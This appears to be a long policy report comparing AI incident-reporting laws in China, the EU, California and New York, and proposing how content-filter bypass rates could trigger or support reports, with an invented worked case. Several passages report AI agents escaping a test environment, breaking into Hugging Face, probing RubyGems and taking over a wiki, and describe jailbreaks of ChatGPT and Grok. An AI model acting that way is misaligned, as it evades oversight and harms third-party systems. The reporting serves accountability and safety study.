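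Enforcement is also uncertain. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), questions whether China can enforce the standard's stricter measures when its companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, reports that authorities did remove 960,000 pieces of AI-generated material in three months of a campaign. But the figure has no denominator, and it doesn't show whether the material came from services that had passed the tests. Fixed pass marks applied before release can't show this either, which is one reason China has separate duties to report incidents.

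### Evidence on compliance

In June 2024, four months after TC260-003 came out, the best model in *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), a Chinese safety test, refused only 70% of risky questions. The questions weren't from an official assessment, but the result was 25 points below the 95% pass mark, which suggests the mark was demanding at the time.

More recent models do better. Cui and colleagues put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. They took 2,100 from a public set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. Among the Chinese models, Qwen3 scored 98.0% for compliant content and GLM-4.7 scored 91.6%, while the older Yi-34B scored 73.2%. Five of the 11 foreign models also met the threshold, including Claude 4.5 at 98.3% and GPT-5.1 at 95.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short at 84.2%.

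Chinese models had higher average compliance than foreign models in all six question categories. The gap was widest on socialist core values and the Chinese constitution and narrower on commercial matters, so part of the foreign models' shortfall reflects politics. Some of the high scores came from refusing borderline questions, which the safe-content test rewards. Most of the questions were public, so developers could have trained on them.

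Companies rarely publish safety results, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a filed model passed its company's own assessment easily, passed narrowly after several attempts, or missed a mark and the company promised to improve. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and most of the period came before the 2025 standard took effect.

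## What incident reporting laws require and where a bypass rate fits

China's pass marks apply before a provider launches a service, while incident reporting laws apply after launch, when something has gone wrong. None of the five duties in the table requires a company to calculate a bypass rate or keep it below a limit. The duties in the EU, California and New York depend mostly on harm, so a company usually does not have to report a bypass that hurts nobody. Only the Chinese duty makes illegal output a sufficient reason to report.

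| Duty | Who reports to whom | Trigger | First deadline | Contents | Is a bypass enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | Model provider to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Dates, harm, events, model, evidence, response, recommendations; causes can follow later | Only if it leads to a listed harm |
| EU, high-risk systems | System provider to national authorities | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | No list in the article itself | Only if it leads to a listed harm |
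| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developer to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Much as in California | No |
| China | Service provider to the authorities | Illegal content or illegal use that the provider discovers | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | No fixed list | Yes, if the content is illegal |

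### The EU duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable and widespread enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A separate image generator may fall below that threshold even if the chatbot that calls it doesn't.

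Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
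- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A bypass easily counts as a malfunction, but most bypasses lead to none of these results. For prohibited pictures, the item most likely to apply is the one on fundamental rights, the only one without the word "serious". Read literally, it could cover a single fake nude of a real person, since making one may well breach data protection law. A company could reply that the term "serious incident" implies a certain scale, and the Act sets no numerical threshold.

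The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for companies that sign it. After becoming aware of its model's involvement, a company has two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights. The code is more specific than the Act on cybersecurity breaches, which are not a separate item in the Act's definition.

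The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A bypass figure fits in the two remaining items, which can be reported later. One is an analysis of the root cause, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The other is any related pattern found through monitoring, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses".

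Suppose a company learns on March 2 that its model contributed to a serious injury. The first report is due by March 17. If the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by April 14, and at least every four weeks after that. If the company resolves it on May 1, the final report is due by June 30. The company therefore has almost four months to measure how often similar requests get past its filters, provided it keeps a working copy of the filter stack as it was at the time of the incident.

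The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies must report near misses only in connection with an actual serious incident, so even a thousand bypasses that were near misses would not have to be reported on their own.

The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may still hesitate to report, because the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their annual turnover for breaking the rules.

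### How unclear the threshold is

Disputes over OpenAI's security incidents in 2026 show how differently people can interpret "serious", although none of the incidents involved a content filter. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. It filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers say its agents targeted in May. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks there, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty rather narrowly.

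In another incident, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when it arrived. But Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Nobody had shown measurable harm, so it's unclear which of the code's deadlines applied, if any.

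It is also unclear whether companies must report incidents involving models they have never released. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites lawyers who think the exclusion exempts all testing. The Commission may soon have to take a position. On December 6, it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

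The same exclusion affects filter testing. A company probably has nothing to report if its own testers get a prohibited answer from an unreleased model, but it does have something to report if a customer gets the same answer after release and someone is seriously hurt as a result.

### The EU duty for high-risk systems

A separate duty covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement or the safety of regulated products. A general chatbot or image generator isn't high-risk just because it can produce prohibited content, so this duty will apply to few of the bypasses discussed so far.

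The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report an incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. They generally have 15 days, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement includes unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where the conduct originated or the company is based. The first report can be incomplete.

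Article 73 also requires a company to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the incident's causes. Retraining a faulty filter during the investigation could have that effect. The company can avoid this by preserving the old version and its logs.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the rules on most high-risk systems, and August 2, 2028 for those connected with regulated products. The postponement covers the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a different chapter that is not among the postponed provisions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it has little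 or nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect, which makes December 2027 the realistic start date. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

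- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law doesn't count information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

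A user's bypass of a filter is reportable only under the item on catastrophic harm, and only once the harm has happened. A deepfake that ruins one person's life is far below the threshold. So is a filter failure that gives a would-be attacker real help, if the police arrest the attacker in time to prevent the harm. The reporting deadline, which is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, applies only to incidents that qualify.

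From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the general deadline to 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its list of incidents largely follows California's. The broader version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also included critical failures of technical controls that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a developer might have had to report a serious bypass before anyone was hurt.

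Under both laws, bypass figures could appear outside incident reports, in the frameworks that large developers must publish. These frameworks explain how developers reduce catastrophic risks and judge whether their safeguards are adequate. A bypass rate for a biological-weapons filter would be natural evidence to include, but neither law requires one.

### China

Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to remove or disable unlawful AI-generated content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers synthetic media such as deepfakes, require providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and make a "timely" report to the internet regulator and other authorities.

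Neither duty depends on injury, damage or the number of people affected, so a single illegal picture can be reportable. "Illegal" has a broad meaning in China, which is why the standard's list of 31 risks was so controversial. A deepfake that breaks only the company's own rules would not be reportable.

If providers applied the duty literally, a service that gives 10 million answers a day, of which one in 100,000 is illegal, would have to report 100 answers a day. Providers presumably group or select cases, but the duty includes no rule for doing so. A guide from the standards committee TC260 may help them set priorities. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) describes it as a method for grading and classifying incidents in generative AI services, with "information content" incidents as a separate class. The guide is practical guidance, so its grades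 don't replace the legal duty to report.

The duty begins only when a provider discovers the content, so a provider that hardly looks for it will have little to report. The European and American deadlines create a similar incentive not to look, because they also start when the company learns of the incident.

### Three test cases

In the first case, a user gets a fake nude picture of a colleague from an image service and keeps it to himself. In the second, a faulty update disables the output check for ten hours, 5,000 such pictures of real people reach users, and many end up on social media. In the third, a text model gives a user expert-level help towards a biological weapon. The company discovers the conversation a week later, and nobody has been hurt.

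| Law | One image | 5,000 images after an update | Dangerous technical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | Arguable | Probably reportable | Not reportable without a listed harm |
| EU, high-risk systems | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California and New York | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable without catastrophic harm |
| China | Reportable if the provider finds it | Reportable | Reportable if the content or use is illegal |
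| EU and UK platform law | Little effect | Duties to assess and reduce risk | Little effect unless someone shares it |

The EU entries assume that the model has systemic risk. For the 5,000 images, it becomes very hard to argue that the company infringed no fundamental rights, and some victims may suffer serious harm to their mental health, which the code explicitly includes. The company could cover similar incidents in one report if they happened within the reporting period. If the images came from another company's app built on the model, the app's developer would have no duty under Article 55. The code only calls for the model's provider to make it easy for such developers to share what they know.

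The last of the three bypasses could do by far the most damage, yet in Europe and the United States the company can probably wait to report it until someone acts on the instructions. Under the EU code, it is a near miss. Many companies would contact the police voluntarily, as OpenAI does with some threats of violence, but such a referral is not an incident report and may never reach an AI regulator. Help with hacking would become reportable sooner, because the code's five-day deadline applies to a serious cyberattack even if nobody is injured.

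If the single image showed the sexual abuse of a child, a US company that knew about it would have to report it to NCMEC under child exploitation law, regardless of how the filter had failed.

#### What platform law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act mainly regulate services that carry users' material. They become relevant when someone posts a generated picture, or when the generator is part of a social network, as Grok is on X. Both require these services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, with heavier duties for the largest ones. A platform that adds an image generator, or makes a major change to one, may have to assess the risk before launch. In January 2026, the European Commission and Ofcom each opened an investigation of X under these laws over Grok's sexualised images, without needing an incident report from xAI.

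Neither law imposes a general duty to report a filter failure within a fixed number of days. The Digital Services Act does require hosting services to tell the police if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. That could apply to the conversation about a biological weapon, if a private chatbot counts as a hosting service. It has also been unclear how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots, because a private conversation with a model involves no sharing between users. In February 2026 the UK government said it would close this gap.

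### When weak filters make a product illegal

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has contained a ban that depends on how well filters work. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A company breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

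A bypass rate could be evidence on both conditions. If testers find a plainly worded request that produces a prohibited image in eight of ten attempts, the outcome is clearly reproducible. If they need 5,000 attempts to get one image, the company has a better defence, though that rate could still mean many victims on a service with millions of users. The Act gives no number for "reliably", so regulators and courts will have to decide how much failure the word allows.

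Under the ban, how quickly a company fixes a fault also matters. In the second test case, a company that noticed the faulty update within an hour and fixed it would be in a stronger position than one that waited for complaints, even if both had the same bypass rate the month before.

For adults, the ban covers only "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activity. The estimate of 3 million Grok images included swimwear, so a regulator couldn't treat it as a count of violations.

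The ban does not require companies to report anything. It gives them a reason to measure how well their filters work, but it may also discourage them from recording a bad result.

### Trigger, evidence or statistic

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Their seven dimensions for describing such systems help to separate three possible roles for a bypass figure. It could trigger a report, serve as evidence within one, or appear as a regular statistic whether or not anything has gone wrong. The first two columns below summarise their framework, and the others apply it to bypass figures.

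| Dimension | Options | Trigger | Evidence | Periodic statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Mainly accountability | Both | Mainly learning |
| Senders and recipients | Users, victims, third parties, staff, companies, governments | Company to regulator | Company to regulator | Company to regulator and public |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Whatever the law covers | The type that occurred | All types, listed separately |
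| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near miss or harm event | Harm event and related near misses | Any level |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory after an incident | Either |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential | Open |
| Follow-up | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Regulatory action | Audit of the cause | Disclosure and comparison |

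The level of risk is the most useful dimension here. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a filter that misses a certain kind of request. It becomes a situation when the system is exposed to the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, and a harm event is one that did. A bypass rate from a laboratory test describes a hazard, while most incident laws apply to harm events. For some content, especially sexual images of real children, delivering it is already a harm, so the near-miss category hardly applies.

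#### As a trigger

No law in the comparison requires a company to report because its bypass rate has passed a limit. A rate averaged over a long period would also be a poor way to detect a short fault, which may raise the average only slightly. Suppose the image service in the second test case receives 1,000 prohibited requests an hour and normally has a bypass rate of 1%. During the ten-hour fault, the rate is 50%, which produces the 5,000 images. Over a 30-day month, the service has 12,100 bypasses in 720,000 prohibited requests, or 1.7%. The monthly rate rises by less than a percentage point, although about two fifths of the month's bypasses happened during the fault.

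A trigger also gives companies a motive to keep the figure low by testing less or choosing easier prompts. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People share mistakes more freely if they don't expect a fine. The EU is nevertheless trying to combine them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, lists both early warning and accountability among the aims of reporting. The assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing reduces the conflict, but doesn't remove it while the authority that receives the report can also impose penalties.

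#### As evidence

Current law best supports using a bypass rate to help explain an incident after it happens. The AI Office will want to know whether the filter failed once by chance or had been failing for months. To find out, the company can repeat the request 1,000 times on the preserved version. Two prohibited answers would mean that chance played a large part, while 400 would mean that the filter was failing often on that kind of request. The company can report either result under the code's items on root causes and near misses, but those items don't require a rate, a denominator or an error margin, so a written explanation without figures could also satisfy them.

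The code's wording limits this role to safeguards against systemic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. These safeguards may not include a filter for celebrity deepfakes.

#### As a periodic statistic

Platform law offers the closest legal model for publishing a figure regularly. The Digital Services Act requires transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated content moderation, and OpenAI already publishes reports under the Act. But the requirement covers moderation of content that users provide, so it may not apply to a filter on what a model generates. In the UK, Ofcom can require the largest services to publish information on how common illegal content is and how many users have encountered it. Those figures are closer to violation prevalence than to a bypass rate.

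Measuring the bypass rate regularly would also show how much the incident reports leave out. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. The authority can interpret its reports with some confidence because it knows roughly what share is missing. A random sample of outputs could provide the same information for generative-AI services. If the sample implies 2,000 prohibited images in a month and the company has recorded 40 through complaints and staff reports, the company knows about only 2% of the cases.

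## Putting bypass figures into an incident report

European law already has a rate-based reporting duty for medical devices. Many problems with a device are too minor to report individually, and the manufacturer expects some of them. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) therefore requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in how often such problems occur, or how severe they are, if the extra risk could outweigh the device's benefits. Casus Consulting's *MDCG working group draft manufacturer trend report form guidance documents* gives the example of adhesive patches that cause more skin rashes than their technical documentation predicts.

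Bypasses resemble those rashes in that a large image service will always have some, and a sudden rise usually matters more than any single one. Two features of the medical rule seem worth copying. The manufacturer has to choose its statistical method and observation period in advance, so it can't later pick a test that makes the rise disappear. Under draft guidance in the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, it would also report the number of events and the number of devices on the market for the two periods before the trend appeared, the period of detection and, if the case is still open, the next two periods. For a content filter, the equivalent counts would be prohibited outputs and delivered outputs.

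### Detecting and confirming a change

The following case is invented. An image service receives 2 million requests a day. At 8 a.m. on May 10, 2027, it switches to version 4.3 of its prompt rewriter. Every night the company runs a fixed set of 1,000 held-out prompts, all of them prohibited requests. With version 4.2, 12 of them ended in an unsafe image. On the first night with version 4.3, 31 do. Over the same period, the rejection share falls from 4.0% to 3.1% of live requests, or 18,000 fewer rejections a day. (The failure rate on the test is also 3.1%, but that is a coincidence.)

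The fall in rejections could be good or bad news, since a better rewriter also leaves later filters less to block. The test is easier to interpret. Suppose eight prompts fail with both versions, four only with the old one and 23 only with the new one. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt shows a rise in the failure rate of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.9. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in 10,000.

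A nightly test will also produce false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, the company could expect up to nine false signs of a rise each year. It should therefore run both versions on a second held-out set before reporting anything. Here the old version fails on 13 prompts and the new one on 30, which is again significant. Requiring a significant rise on both sets reduces false alarms to about one every four years.

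Reviewers who don't know which version made each image then check the judge's verdicts. Engineers run the later prompt check on both the original and the rewritten requests to find which layer failed. In 17 of the 23 new failures, the check blocks the user's wording but passes the rewriter's, so the fault is mainly in the rewriter, although the violations get past a different filter. The company restores version 4.2 at 8 p.m. on May 12, after 60 hours, and keeps a copy of 4.3 for the investigation.

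A complaint from outside the company can start the same procedure. Companies that sign the EU's code must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If the nightly test has never included the kind of request in the complaint, the company can run that request a few hundred times on both the current version and an older one.

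### Estimating outputs and people

Reviewers examine 2,000 images drawn at random from those delivered during the fault and find three violations, or 0.15%. The service delivered about 1,938,000 images a day, so the estimate is 2,900 violations a day. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 600 to 8,500. With the Wilson method, the lower end would be about 1,000, which is another reason to choose the method in advance. Over the full 60 hours, the estimate is 7,300 violations, with an interval from 1,500 to 21,000.

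Multiplying 2 million requests by the test's failure rate of 3.1% would give 62,000 violations a day, more than 20 times the estimate from the sample. The old version also let some violations through, so the update didn't cause all 7,300. If live violations rose in proportion to test failures, the update caused about 4,500 of them, but the company can't know this without a sample from before the update.

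The number of people affected is even less certain. One of the three violations is a sexualised picture of an identifiable adult. Scaling up from that one image gives 2,400 such pictures, with an interval of about 60 to 13,500. Several may show the same person, and the company can't see which ones users posted elsewhere. At this stage it should report the number of images and say that it doesn't know the number of people.

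### Deciding what to file and what to withhold

The pictures of real people might make this case reportable under current EU law, since no rise in a bypass rate is enough by itself. The company shouldn't wait for narrower intervals before filing. Under the medical guidance, the detailed trend document is optional for the first report, which is sensible. The European Commission's draft form also has a field for the expected date of the next report.

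The template below adapts these ideas to content filters.

| Field | What to enter | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Service, model, rewriter and filters | Public |
| Dates | Start, detection, containment and end of the fault | Public |
| Layer that failed | Its general name, and how it failed | Name public after containment; mechanism for the regulator only |
| Test rates before and after | Counts, percentages, intervals, method and judge | Public |
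| Test prompts | Full wording, outputs and each filter's decision | Regulator, through secure access |
| Live estimate | Outputs delivered, sample size, violations found and interval | Public |
| Severity | Number of violations of each type, and whether they show real people or children | Summary public; images and identities restricted |
| People affected | Estimate or "unknown", and any steps to inform them | Numbers public |
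| Fix | What the company changed and when | General description public; rules and thresholds for the regulator only |
| Retest | Results on old prompts, new variants, permitted requests and live outputs | Results public; wordings that still work for the regulator only |
| Next report | Date, or the reason for closing the case | Public |

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) warns that information about incidents and misuse could help malicious actors. It also notes that full confidentiality in other industries has allowed conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. The best compromise is probably to withhold the wording that defeats a filter and publish the number of times the filter failed.

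The company should also delay publishing some statistics. A table with a 40% filter failure rate for one narrow category would show people where to try next, so the company should publish it only after fixing the weakness in every version still available, including those that other companies' apps use. Nobody should attach an illegal image to a report. The regulator can arrange lawful access to the evidence if needed.

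The public part of the first notice might read:

> **First notice, May 13, 2027 (invented case).** At 08:00 on May 10, the company released version 4.3 of the software that rewords image requests. More prohibited images then reached users. The company detected the change on May 11, confirmed it on May 12, and restored version 4.2 at 20:00 that day. On 1,000 test prompts, unsafe results rose from 12 (1.2%; 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%) to 31 (3.1%; 2.2% to 4.4%). The prompts ask for prohibited images, so these rates do not apply to ordinary requests. In a random sample of 2,000 images delivered during the fault, reviewers found three violations, which implies about 2,900 a day (600 to 8,500), or 7,300 in total (1,500 to 21,000). The total includes violations that would have occurred without the fault. One of the three was a sexualised image of an identifiable adult, and the other two showed extreme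 violence. Reviewers found no sexual images of children, but the sample is too small to rule them out. The number of people affected is unknown. Version 4.2 remains in use while the company repairs the new version. The retest is pending, and the next report is due on May 27. The regulator has the prompts, logs and technical details in a confidential annex.

The sentence about children matters because finding none in a sample of 2,000 images doesn't rule them out. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a share of up to 0.15%, or about 7,300 images over the 60 hours. The company should therefore run a dedicated detector on all 4.8 million images rather than rely on the sample.

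### Why the retest belongs in the record

In June 2026, researchers at the British AI security company Mindgard showed they could get ChatGPT to produce sexual and violent images that OpenAI's rules prohibit. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which relays a BBC report, quotes OpenAI's reply that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), also based on the BBC report, the researchers said that small changes to the prompts still produced disturbing images. They had also made nude deepfakes of real people, a problem OpenAI had said was solved.

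Both sides could be right, because a new safeguard may stop the requests that researchers reported but miss close variants. The published exchange contains no success rates from before or after the fix, so an outsider can't tell whether the safeguards cut the success rate from, say, 80% to 5% or only to 75%. A retest with counts would have made the disagreement much easier to settle.

The case also shows why a retest should include more than direct requests for prohibited content. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was most alarmed that the model had produced explicit material without specific instructions. A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) described similar findings by Mindgard about Grok. A regulator that receives the confidential part of a report can warn other companies to check for the same weakness without disclosing it publicly.

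Stein and colleagues cite evidence from health care that incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. For a content filter, that should mean keeping the report open until the fix passes a retest.

### Updating and closing the report

For its update on May 27, the company in the invented case reviews 20,000 images from the 60 hours of the fault and 20,000 from the days before it. This takes about 220 hours at 20 seconds an image. The reviewers find 26 violations in the first sample and 11 in the second. The revised estimate is 6,300 violations during the fault, and its interval is much narrower (4,100 to 9,200). About 3,600 of those are above the normal level (750 to 6,500). Seven of the 26 violations show identifiable people, which implies about 1,700 such images during the fault (700 to 3,500).

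The company then tests version 4.4, the repaired rewriter. Someone who hasn't seen the fix writes ten new variants of each of the 23 prompts that newly failed in May.

| Failures | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 (faulty) | Version 4.4 (repaired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 prompts | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| 230 new variants | 5 | 142 | 6 |
| 1,000 permitted requests (wrong refusals) | 21 | 18 | 24 |

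If the company had only blocked the exact prompts that had got past the filter, the first row might have looked just as good, but the second would have stayed close to 142. The third row shows whether the repair works simply by refusing more requests.

Before closing the case, the company should check that version 4.4 is not worse than 4.2 by more than a limit set in advance, such as half a percentage point on the original prompts. Finding no significant difference between the versions would not be enough. If three prompts fail only with 4.4 and four only with 4.2, the 95% interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.4. The repair passes because the whole interval is below the half-point limit.

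Version 4.4 goes live on June 7. Two weeks later, reviewers find 10 violations in another 20,000 delivered images, close to the 11 found before the fault, and the company files its final report. If any of these checks had failed, it would have filed another update and left the case open.

### Which event should trigger a report

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested how different criteria work on ten AI incidents. Their framework is meant for deciding when an incident needs an international response, but the same problems arise when a company decides whether to report to a national regulator. Under the framework, five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

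One of the five was the flood of sexualised Grok images, which peaked at around 6,700 an hour. Each image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, so the incident qualified only after the researchers grouped the images. Even then, the result depended partly on judgement. Gomez and colleagues write that the group reached level 4, the minimum for escalation on severity, but also that it didn't reach that level in any single category of harm.

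Four possible triggers give four different results when applied to the invented case as it stood on May 13. The limits in the second column are also invented.

| Trigger | Example | Invented case on May 13 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grave output | Any sexual image of a child | None found yet | Large numbers of less serious images |
| Absolute rate | Violations exceed 0.1% of delivered outputs | Unclear: 0.15%, interval 0.03% to 0.44% | Short faults, and grave outputs that are very rare |
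| Change from baseline | A significant rise, confirmed on a second set | Met | Services that have always been bad, and slow deterioration |
| People harmed | More than 1,000 people | Unknown | Harm that the company can't see |

All four have precedents elsewhere. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The EU's financial cybersecurity rules, known as DORA, use several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 10% of users, and disruption lasting over 24 hours. Banks compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. California's frontier AI law counts deaths and serious injuries, though its threshold is very high.

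A change from baseline is the best main trigger for escalating bypasses, because a large service will always have some violations. Gomez and colleagues make a similar argument about continuous harms. If the mere presence of these harms triggers escalation, the alarm is constant and meaningless, but if it doesn't, the harms go unnoticed. They propose watching for unusual changes in the harms' rate, severity or distribution.

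The baseline should also stay fixed until the regulator agrees to change it. A company that compares each month only with the one before may never find a significant rise, even if the bypass rate grows by 3% a month and doubles in two years. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories of harm, developers will in effect set their own baselines, which nobody can compare.

A regulator could combine the four triggers. Companies would report any output on a short list of grave types, any confirmed rise in the bypass rate, and any rate above a fixed ceiling. The ceiling would cover services whose rate has always been high. The regulator would use the estimated number of people harmed to decide how urgently to respond, since that estimate is usually too uncertain for deciding whether a report is due.

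### The case for numerical triggers, and the objections

Without a number, a company has to decide for itself whether its failure was "serious", and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm to health. A rule such as "a significant rise on two sets of 1,000 prompts" is narrower, but an auditor can check from the logs whether the company followed it. The rule also applies before anyone knows how much harm has resulted, which matters because developers are often the only ones who can see a failure early, and they have the least incentive to report it.

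A numerical trigger risks rewarding companies for testing less. If the company in the invented case had used 100 prompts instead of 1,000, it would have had only about a 2% chance of detecting the same rise at the 5% significance level. The rule should therefore set a minimum test size, specify how often companies must test, and treat a missed test as reportable. A regulator can also send secret prompts of its own.

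Companies may also change how they define or count failures to stay below the reporting limit. If the limit is 30 failures in 1,000 prompts, a company with 31 could get to 29 by reclassifying two borderline images. Or it could divide one fault among three apps and report none of them, because each is below the limit. The regulator can reduce the first risk by having independent raters judge old and new outputs together without knowing which is which. DORA already addresses the second by requiring financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause.

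A third worry is that trivial reports will overwhelm the regulator. If companies had to report every prohibited image, the invented service would file over a million reports a year at the fault's rate of violations. A change trigger would produce one report for the whole fault, and the company could report its normal level of violations periodically as a statistic. Some unimportant reports would remain, because a statistically significant rise may still be small. The medical rule deals with this by also requiring a significant effect on the balance of benefits and risks, and a filter rule could set a minimum size for the rise.

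All these rules work better if honest reporting doesn't automatically lead to punishment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that organisations are unsure what liability they face for documenting and sharing incidents, and recommends confidential reporting channels. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to apply two principles from aviation to the EU's AI rules: separating reports from liability, and having an independent body investigate. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines. *Beyond Training* argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them.

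The protection could spare a company that reports a fault promptly from a fine for the report itself, but the company should remain liable if it leaves the fault unrepaired or falsifies the figures. Otherwise it could escape liability just by filing a report. Independent investigators wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

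### How regulators choose which reports to read

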